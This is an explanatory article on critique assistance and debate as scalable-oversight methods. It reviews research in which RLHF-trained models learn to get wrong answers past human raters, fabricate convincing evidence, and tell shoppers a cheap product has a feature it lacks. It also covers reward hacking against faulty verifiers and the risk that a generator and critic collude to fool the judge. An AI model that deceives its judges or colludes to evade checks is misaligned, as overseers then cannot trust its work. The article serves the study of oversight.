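# Critique assistance when the critic is no more capable than the model it checks

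## The generator, the critic and the judge, and what equal ability means

Critique assistance is a way of supervising AI systems in which one model points out flaws in another model's output before a judge rates it. It belongs to scalable oversight, which studies how people, or weaker models they trust, can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check on their own. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of the method at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. A language model wrote critical comments on summaries, and human raters read them while looking for flaws.

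In critique assistance, a generator produces an answer, such as a summary, a program or a proof. A critic reads the question and the answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer. A judge, either a person or a language model and usually less capable than the other two, reads the question, the answer and the critique, then accepts or rejects the answer. Some papers call the generator the "proposer", "policy", "consultant" or "Alice", and the critic "Bob".

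Sometimes the verdict only determines whether someone uses the answer, but in training it becomes the reward that shapes the generator's later answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and developers fit a reward model, a second network that predicts those ratings. A training algorithm then adjusts the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings more often. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with a language model, whose verdict supplies the reward. This makes feedback affordable on tasks with no automatic test, but training can also reward the model for exploiting any systematic error its AI judge makes.

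### Three protocols

In consultancy, the judge hears only one side. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judge, who had not read the story in question, weighed two possible answers to a question about it while talking with a single expert who had read it. Half the time, the researchers assigned the expert the wrong answer to defend. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones train a model to sound truthful.

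Open consultancy is milder because the generator chooses which answer to defend. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that their judge was equally convinced whether the generator had chosen correctly or not. They warned that training on such verdicts could amplify the generator's mistakes. Ordinary chatbot use is much the same. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a user typically reviews one model's answer with nobody arguing against it.

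Critique assistance supplies objections that the judge would otherwise lack. The generator answers, the critic comments on the answer, and the judge reads both before deciding. This procedure does not specify how to reward the critic. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate critiques written by people, so it was not rewarded or penalized according to whether the judge accepted the answer.

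In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) originally proposed debate as a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. Training pushes each agent to maximise its own chance of winning. When Michael and colleagues ran debates between people, they scored each debater by log₂ of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. They scored the judge by log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round, which rewarded judges for reporting their uncertainty honestly and discouraged unnecessary rounds.

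A newer form gives the two sides different jobs. In the Google DeepMind paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a generator solve a mathematics problem and a critic argue that the solution was wrong. They sampled the judge's verdict eight times. The generator receives r, the fraction of votes that accept the solution, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accept it, the generator receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A longer version gives the generator a rebuttal. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the generator's first answer at deployment, so the critic's only purpose is to make the training reward more accurate.

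| Protocol | Who speaks, in order | Generator's reward in training | Critic's reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Generator answers and argues; the judge may ask questions | The judge's acceptance | There is no critic |
| Critique assistance | Generator answers; critic comments | The judge's acceptance | Left open by the protocol |
| Debate (generator and critic) | Generator answers; critic objects; generator may reply | r, the share of votes that accept | 1 − r |

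In debate without a rebuttal, the judge sees a question, an answer and a critique, just as in critique assistance. The two methods differ in how the critic is trained. Comparing them only at the moment of judging therefore leaves out most of what debate is supposed to add, which is pressure on both models during training.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A judge can fail by accepting a wrong answer (a false acceptance, or false positive) or by rejecting a correct one (a false rejection, or false negative). In an invented example, a judge rates 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, first without critiques and then with a critique of each answer.

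| | Judge alone | Judge with critique |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 18 | 9 |
| False acceptance rate | 60% | 30% |
| Correct answers rejected (of 70) | 7 | 14 |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 20% |
| All verdicts that are right (of 100) | 75 | 77 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 18 of 81 (22%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |

Accuracy has barely moved. The critic has halved the false acceptances and doubled the false rejections, and because correct answers outnumber wrong ones the two changes nearly cancel. For training, though, the second column is a good deal better. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, give the relevant quantity for errors that strike at random: the strength of the learning signal scales with

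J = 1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false rejection rate).

Here J rises from 0.3 to 0.5. A critic that led the judge to reject everything would cut false acceptances to zero but raise false rejections to 100%, leaving J at zero and the generator with nothing to learn from. So a fall in false acceptances does not by itself show that a critic helps.

J weights the two errors equally, but in training false acceptances usually do more harm. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains that a false rejection withholds reward from a good answer, while a false acceptance reinforces the generator's flawed reasoning. The false acceptance rate can then climb during training, because the generator produces more of the flawed answers that earned reward, and the judge sees them more often.

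In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed this under controlled conditions by training small language models on decimal sums with a deliberately corrupted verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers written in a common format, the models stopped using that format and ended up close to the performance they would have reached with a clean verifier. When it accepted any answer close to the correct one, the false acceptance rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps and progress stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models started writing code-like text with arbitrary numbers at the end, and true performance fell to near zero. Performance could collapse even when false acceptances were very rare at the start.

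The asymmetry has limits. Gupta and Joshi conclude that what matters most is whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. Random mistakes in either direction mostly slow learning, and false rejections across a whole domain can also hold a model back permanently. Keywords in arithmetic are also crude triggers compared with a persuasive argument. Still, rewarding a generator for convincing a judge pushes it to find exactly the errors it can repeat.

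### Three senses of "as capable"

The claim that a critic is as capable as the generator can mean that the two are the same model, that they are equally good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, or that they are equally good at persuading the judge.

The simplest arrangement is to use the same model in both roles. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model jointly on writing and critiquing, and reasoned that as a critic it should also know about any mistake it "knows about" as a writer. Kenton and colleagues likewise used one set of weights in their 2026 experiment and changed only the prompt and the role. But by the same logic, if the model lacks the knowledge to identify an invalid step when it writes a proof, there is no obvious reason why it should have that knowledge when it reads the proof back.

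A model's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones is measured by counting how many answers in a set it labels correctly. Two unrelated models might each label 80 of 100 answers correctly but get a different 20 wrong, so each could catch many of the other's mistakes. A model and its copy would tend to get the same 20 wrong, so the copy would be a much less useful critic despite having the same score.

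Skill at judging whether an answer is correct also differs from skill at solving the task. Elasky and colleagues used stronger models as generator and critic, and weaker models as judges. On programming problems, gpt-oss-120B solved 67.7% by itself and its judge, gpt-oss-20B, solved 59.0%. In the other pairing, Qwen3.5-35B solved 65.2% and its judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 52.0%. Yet in both pairings the critic and the judge were about equally good at judging whether a given answer was correct. The stronger model therefore had no critic's advantage, which is the margin by which a critic beats the unaided judge at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

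Models with the same weights can still differ in how persuasive they are. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues in 2026, the generator and the critic shared every weight, so they were equal by the same-model standard. Without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards lengthy text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute the imbalance to the order of speaking, because the critic can tailor its attack to an answer it has already seen, whereas the generator has to write an answer that will withstand any attack.

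True claims are also not reliably more persuasive than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared language models that argued for true claims with models that argued for false ones. The two were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their own view. The models arguing for false claims were less persuasive than the others only when the listener was already confident of the truth. This is a problem for critique assistance, since a judge who needs a critic's help will often be unsure.

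### Finding a flaw and avoiding one

Saunders and colleagues argue that a critic can help even if it is no more capable than the generator, because recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. They are answering an objection they raise themselves, that a model that understood the flaws in its answer could perhaps have avoided them. They draw a comparison with computational complexity theory, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, but most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P.

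In one test task, the generator receives a logical formula made of many short clauses and has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding such an assignment may take a long search. A critique only has to name one clause that fails, and the judge can confirm the failure by looking up the values of that clause's three variables.

Critique assistance needs both of the advantages in this example. It must be easier for the critic to find a flaw than for the generator to avoid it, and easier for the judge to confirm a stated flaw than to find it unaided. Irving and colleagues extend this idea to three levels of difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks, can only judge the results of harder ones, and need someone to point out the flaws in the results of still harder ones. Those objections may also be flawed, which is why debate goes back and forth. Jan Leike, who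 co-wrote the 2022 critique paper, went further in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* and called it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation.

Some recent evidence for this comes from difficult mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to open-ended problems step by step. Judged against human annotations, the share of steps a model labelled correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. This comparison slightly overstates the models' checking ability, because a model that approved every step would score as high at checking as it had at solving. Only the margin above that score reflects any ability to catch mistakes.

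The principle also has exceptions. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Checking it may raise complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on the effects of climate change. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) adds that checking takes little effort only once somebody has specified what counts as correct, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work in which models generated better than they verified. It seems safest to treat the gap as specific to each task and measure it each time.

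Even where checking an answer is easier than producing it, an equally capable critic can fail in two ways. It may miss a flaw, most plausibly when the generator erred for lack of knowledge that the critic also lacks. Or it may detect a problem but not report it, either because it cannot put the problem into words or because its training doesn't reward reporting it. Debate addresses the missing incentive by rewarding the critic whenever the judge rejects the answer. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton caution that even in theory this gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and that models that were already somewhat misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

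## How a model comes to persuade raters of wrong answers

A generator can become good at getting wrong answers accepted without intending to mislead, because training on the judge's verdicts reduces the errors the judge catches and reinforces the ones it misses.

Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct, 40% are clumsily wrong and 10% are convincingly wrong. The judge accepts 80% of the correct answers, 20% of the clumsy errors and 80% of the convincing errors. In each round of training, the developers keep only the accepted answers and train the generator to reproduce the mix that remains.

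| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| Clumsy errors | 40% | 14% | 4% |
| Convincing errors | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| Share of all answers accepted | 56% | 71% | 78% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 32% | 50% | 68% |

The generator has improved a good deal, but the judge, which has not changed, now misses two thirds of the remaining errors. If the questions had been too hard for the generator to answer correctly, and it had started with the same four clumsy errors for every convincing one, acceptance would have risen from 32% to 68% even though every answer was wrong.

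Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. In the idealised form of RLHF that they analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes for reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If a share p of the original model's answers has some flaw, training changes that share by

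p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the flawed answers, m₀ is its average over the rest, and Z is its average over all answers. The flaw spreads whenever m₁ is larger than m₀, whatever the model knows or wants. If p is zero the change is zero, so this process can amplify an error but cannot introduce one that the model never makes. And because the exponential gives extra weight to high rewards, a few rare but very highly rated flawed answers can be enough when β is large, even if flawed answers score worse on average.

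Shapira and colleagues tested the rule on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each question in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all the responses with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several new answers. Choosing from more candidates increased agreement with the error on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher, and reduced it on the rest.

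### The experiment with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in people, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters.

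For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models. A general one was trained on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and a task-specific one was trained on human verdicts on arguments about such stories. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They based this crude reward on a pilot study in which raters had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

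The researchers then hired people to rate answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. For the story questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. For programming, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Raters were paid more for correct verdicts.

| | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after |
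|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of reward-based training, reports a change of −1.8 points for the general reward model, compared with the 9.4-point gain in approval. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only on questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the rise in those rates is not due to a change in which questions the model failed. Raters also spent slightly longer on programs from after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the rise is not due to laziness either. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less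 often when wrong.

The raters' comments show how they missed the errors. On the story questions, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained model's was relevant and sounded authoritative, while the untrained model's was sometimes nonsense. The trained model also defended one answer throughout, whereas the untrained model might start by defending option A and end up defending B. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which led raters to give up on following the logic and rely on tests. In one example, its program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own. The program from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and the rater could easily find its mistake.

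### Doubts about the experiment, and later evidence

This evidence is weaker than it first looked. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and found that the training runs had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward models did not see the story, so they had no way of telling whether an answer was right, and the generator had little chance of learning to answer correctly. In a rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

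Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model being trained and the reward model, switched to a newer model and asked it to reason before answering. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings or rerun the programming task, where they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

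No run tested the situation scalable oversight is meant for, in which the generator has the whole story and the reward model does not.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the original experiment shows much about how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF. Their result also fits the arithmetic above. Being right is the easier way to earn reward when the generator can find correct answers and the judge can recognise them. If neither condition holds, the generator can earn reward only by being persuasive.

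Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, avoided the problem of missing information by controlling what the model knew. Llama-3-8b acted as a shopping assistant for a user who wanted a product with a particular feature. When the Llama assistant's information showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature, it claimed otherwise in 11.8% of cases before RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction, and in 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, the rate of claiming that the cheapest product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options, and concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth but not much more confused about it.

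### How persuasive current models are with people

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the closest evidence on persuasion towards wrong answers. Participants earned money for correct answers to two-option quiz questions while a chat partner steered them towards either the right or the wrong answer. When steering towards the wrong answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, succeeded 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for people with a financial incentive to persuade. Some participants would have been wrong anyway, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. Claude's influence declined over repeated questions.

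Newer models have beaten expert persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or a frontier model. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight paid hours, shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat. AI shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

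Volume seems to explain much of AI's advantage over human debaters. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, as their feeling that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. The effects faded, and among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

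This is only indirect evidence about hiding errors in work that a judge can check. A policy proposal or an appeal for donations has no correct answer, so changing one's mind about it is not necessarily a mistake. By contrast, a judge can run a program or check a quotation against its source, and each claim added to a proof gives a critic another step to attack. The most relevant finding is that participants failed to notice inaccurate claims, but they were having a conversation, nobody had asked them to look for flaws, and no critic replied.

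### Accident, selection and deceit

A persuasive flaw can arise by accident, through selection in training, or through deliberate deceit. Its origin affects whether a critic built from the same model can recognize the flaw and whether that critic has any incentive to hide it.

An accidental flaw is an ordinary mistake that happens to look right. A second copy of the model may well detect a slip, but it probably won't detect an error that comes from missing knowledge. It has no incentive to hide either kind of mistake.

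Selection for answers that persuade raters doesn't determine whether a critic would know that an answer is wrong. The shopping assistant had information that contradicted its claim, so a copy with the same information could object. Where the information was missing, a copy could still point out that the claim had no support. With the cut-off stories, a copy could not have worked out the right answer either, though it might have questioned a made-up statistic. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect their trained model's errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On Wen and colleagues' model, the probe did little better than chance. The model may have had no internal sign of its errors, or the probe may have measured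 the wrong one.

Selection during training favors errors that the raters miss, but it does not by itself give the critic a reason to stay silent about them. A critic that checks different things, for example by running harder tests than the raters did, could therefore expose many of these errors. This advantage shrinks if the critic's comments already help determine the reward, because training then favors errors that the critic also misses. A model trained to care less about reporting what it believes may also carry that habit into its critiques.

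In deceit, the generator recognises that its answer is wrong and tries to get the judge to accept it. A copy of the generator with the same information would probably recognise the flaw too, but whether it reports the flaw depends on why the generator deceived. If the generator was only following an instruction to defend a wrong answer, as in consultancy, a copy instructed to criticise has no reason to hide the flaw. If the model has a lasting goal that the wrong answer serves, the copy shares that goal and has a reason to stay silent or raise a harmless objection instead.

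Selection is hard to distinguish from deceit by looking at outputs. Liang and colleagues measure the correlation between a model's estimated beliefs and its claims. A value near +1 indicates sincerity, even if the beliefs are mistaken, while values near 0 indicate indifference to the truth and values near −1 indicate systematic lying. But a model that lied exactly when the truth was unwelcome would make the same favourable claim every time, so it could look indifferent to the truth.

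There is little evidence so far that preference training makes deliberate deceit more common. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measured how often models respond to harmful requests with answers that look useful but are deliberately wrong. Across six public checkpoints, those with preference training did this slightly less often than those without, but the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of six could easily miss a real effect, and faking help with a harmful request is quite different from deceiving a rater for reward. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* cautions developers against assuming that a model asked to pick the correct side will pick the one it has the best evidence for, and compares the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

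## How many flaws an equally capable critic finds and reports

If training on a judge's verdicts leaves in place the errors the judge misses, critique assistance is useful only when the critic catches those errors. Saunders and colleagues ran the first direct test with one model as both generator and critic.

### One model as writer and critic

The task was to summarise what a short story, encyclopaedia entry or news article said about one topic. Paid raters wrote example summaries, then critiqued model-written summaries, then judged whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful. The researchers fine-tuned a single model on all of this data, teaching it by imitation to write summaries, identify whether a summary had any flaw, write and rate critiques, and revise summaries.

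In the main experiment, raters had to write as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone. Others also saw eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed, ordered by how helpful the model rated them. They could click to adopt any of these and then edit it.

The model that served as critic wrote some of the summaries, and raters wrote the rest. The same raters wrote both honest summaries and deliberately misleading ones. Each misleading summary had a hard-to-spot flaw, which the rater recorded.

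| | Unaided raters | Raters with eight critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that raters found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that the misleading summary's writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The planted flaws provide the best evidence because somebody knew in advance what was wrong. The two detection rates differ by 18 points, and each has a standard error of five points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even so, raters given eight critiques missed more than half of the planted flaws.

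The share of valid critiques hardly changed, which suggests the assistance did not make raters much more gullible. But raters wrote more critiques overall, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary on the same figures. A judge who rejected any answer that drew an objection would therefore reject more correct answers. The experiment could not measure that directly, because every misleading summary had a flaw.

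The evidence is weaker for summaries written by the model itself, which matter most here. Nobody had a list of their flaws, so the rise from 54% to 78% is a rise in objections, not confirmed errors, and raters may have accepted some spurious critiques. The largest increase was in minor flaws, although raters also found more major and critical ones. Most of the model's critiques pointed out something the summary had left out.

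People wrote all of the misleading summaries, so the 45% does not estimate how often a critic catches its own model's errors. The critic also learned from the same pool of raters it was helping. That makes it good at reminding a hurried rater of something a careful one would have noticed, but Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that it was unlikely to write a critique that no rater would have written.

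### Do self-critiques keep up as models improve?

A more capable model is a better critic, but its answers are also harder to fault. Saunders and colleagues compared five models and found that critiques improved faster than summaries became hard to fault. Raters found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the summaries by the weakest models and in more than 30% of those by the strongest. The larger models still wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often than the smaller ones did, even when counting only summaries in which raters had found a flaw.

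If that pattern held in general, a copy of the generator would become a more useful critic with each new model. Saunders and colleagues were careful not to claim this. On their synthetic tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, the pattern was similar but less clear, and they saw no strong reason to think it fundamental. They also did not know whether it would survive reinforcement learning of both roles. Nothing in their experiment rewarded a summary for getting past the critic, so the flaws were whatever an imitator of human writers happened to produce. (OpenAI's code critic of 2024 did involve reinforcement learning, but on the critic's side only.)

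Later results are less encouraging. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open-weight models on nine tasks with known answers. One model solved a problem, and then the same model or a different one labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers measured the usefulness of this check by what they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

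A developer would get close to this improvement by sampling new answers until the checker accepted one. An invented example shows why the improvement can shrink while the checker's accuracy rises.

| | Weaker model checking itself | Stronger model checking itself |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of all it gives | 60% | 80% |
| Correct answers it accepts | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers it accepts | 50% | 80% |
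| Verdicts that are right | 74% | 80% |
| Correct answers, of those it accepts | 73% | 83% |
| Verifier gain | 13 points | 3 points |

The stronger model gives more correct verdicts mainly because it has more correct answers to approve, but it is much worse at detecting its own errors.

The real models followed this pattern. Models that were better at solving the tasks tended to accept more of their own wrong answers, and they did not gain more from checking themselves. Gains were smallest when a model checked itself and largest when it checked models from other families. Training Qwen models to reason made them much better solvers but raised the share of their own wrong answers that they accepted.

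Lu and colleagues suspect that the stronger models do most of the checking before they answer. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. If so, the errors that reach the critic are ones the same model has already checked and missed. The explanation is plausible, though counting phrases is a crude way to detect checking and the families differ in other respects.

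The two studies don't quite contradict each other. The 2022 critic had to write a critique of every summary, even a perfect one, and a person then decided whether it was helpful. The models in the later study had to give a verdict. A model that would have approved its own answer may still name a real flaw if it has to name something, but this is useful only if someone else can tell real flaws from invented ones. Lu and colleagues do undermine the hope that self-checking improves automatically as models get better, though their largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

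### Telling that an answer is poor and saying why

Saunders and colleagues had their model choose between answers in two ways to test whether it could detect more flaws than it could state.

To measure how well the model discriminates, they sampled two answers to a question and kept the one the model considered less likely to contain a flaw. To measure how well it critiques, they sampled two answers, had the model critique each, and asked a person how valid and how severe each critique was, then kept the answer with the milder critique. In both cases they compared the quality of the chosen answer with that of an ordinary sample from the generator.

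One measure was how often people preferred the answer a model chose from a pair to an ordinary sample, with a tie counting as half a win. A model choosing at random would score 50%, and a perfect one would score only 75%, because a random pick from the pair is already the better answer half the time.

These measurements give three gaps. The generator–discriminator gap is the improvement from choosing answers by the model's own yes-or-no judgement. The generator–critic gap is the improvement from choosing them by its critiques. The discriminator–critic gap is the first improvement minus the second. If it is positive, the model can tell that an answer is poor more often than it can say why.

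For summaries, both ways of choosing beat taking an ordinary sample, and the discriminator beat the critic by about the same margin at every model size. This gap was also positive for the logical formulas described earlier, but negative for addition and for a reading comprehension test. The critic could outperform the discriminator because it had help. On these tasks a program confirmed or rejected each critique, so the model could guess which digit was wrong and get credit if the guess was right, but its yes-or-no judgements got no such correction. Across all the tasks, Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap closes as models grow.

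A positive gap can appear even when the model is not holding back an objection it could have made. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise the writing style of a rater whose work tends to have flaws, and mark the answer down without having found any flaw in it. A judge could not use such a suspicion. People chose better answers when they saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, although the results still seemed to fall short of the discriminator's. In a separate test, the model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. Sampling more critiques and scoring the best of them improved its choices, but the improvement seemed to level off below what its plain yes-or-no score achieved.

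Summaries are poorly suited to studying this gap because people disagree about what counts as a flaw. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled long solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the artificial language Lojban, and had experts check them and describe the errors. The researchers asked models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what the error was. Another model compared the stated error with the expert's description.

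| Material | Best model at telling correct from flawed (F1) | Best model at naming the error | Comparison for naming the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | 79% (o3, shown the correct solution) |
| Problems that apply a theorem | 0.87 | 87% | 91% (o3, shown the correct solution) |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% | 60% (human experts) |
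| Arguments with the right verdict on a program but faulty reasons | Not applicable | 40% | 26% (human experts) |

F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that is high when a model accepts most correct solutions and few flawed ones. It covers all solutions, while the naming score covers only the flawed ones, so subtracting one column from the other would be a mistake. Comparing models within each column is safer. On the science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but clearly worse at naming the error. Critics with similarly good verdicts can therefore differ considerably in how useful they are to a judge who needs to know why a solution is flawed.

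Models fall short at naming errors partly because it can be ambiguous which error came first. Even with the correct solution beside the flawed one, OpenAI's o3 agreed with the experts about the first error in the science solutions only 79% of the time. The best model without the correct solution scored ten percentage points lower, so models also overlooked errors that a model could have located with better information.

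The arguments in the bottom row of the table are the most worrying for critique assistance, because they were right about whether a program worked but wrong about why. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them. Human experts did worse, though they also disagreed a good deal among themselves. A critic that correctly calls an answer wrong but gives a false reason would be hard for anyone to catch.

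Recchia and colleagues tested no model newer than o3 and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, and did not single out models checking their own solutions. Newer models still sometimes notice a problem without properly reporting it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave 14 models structural engineering problems in matched pairs, where changing one number or premise made one version impossible. Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of the cases it failed, but in five of those eight it still returned numbers for an impossible state, such as the forces in a beam loaded past collapse. In 14 of 30 cases, Claude Sonnet 5 carried out the check that would reveal the flaw and then drew the wrong conclusion. These flaws were in the question, not in another model's answer, but a judge who read only the final verdict of such a critic would miss an objection in its working.

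### Current models and their own mistakes

A model could overlook its own errors because it lacks the knowledge to recognise them, or because it treats its own text more leniently than other people's. Tsui (2025) separated these possibilities in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own half-finished reply. The blind spot is the share of corrections that disappear when the error is in the model's reply. A model that corrected 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%.

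The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the blind spot on average in the open-weight models, so they were able to make most of the corrections they had missed. Critique assistance avoids this problem because it gives the critic the answer as somebody else's text.

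Tsui had inserted those errors, however. When he took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as external text, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. The models must have lacked the knowledge to recognise some of the others, but nobody knows how many. The way Tsui posed the task may also have lowered the figure. In his illustration of the method, the user states a wrong answer without asking the model to look for mistakes, and a critic explicitly told to look for them might do better.

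The proofs in *Hard2Verify* are closer to the work a developer would want a critic to check. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, and mathematicians labelled 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake. Each score below is the average of a model's accuracy on correct material and its accuracy on flawed material, so a model that guessed at random or approved everything would get 50% when labelling steps.

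| Critic | Labelling each step | Pointing to the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 53.5% |

The weaker critics mostly failed in the same direction, by approving almost every step.

Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been the hardest to find, rather than Gemini being especially bad at finding its own. To rule this out, studies of self-critique need at least one other critic of similar strength to check the same answers.

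*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, on all seven of its benchmarks, agreement among several different models picked out correct answers better than the generator did when it judged its own candidates. The paper concludes that a model cannot adjudicate its own candidates. But the jury used several models as well as different ones, so the result does not show how much of the advantage came from having other models do the checking and how much came from having more of them.

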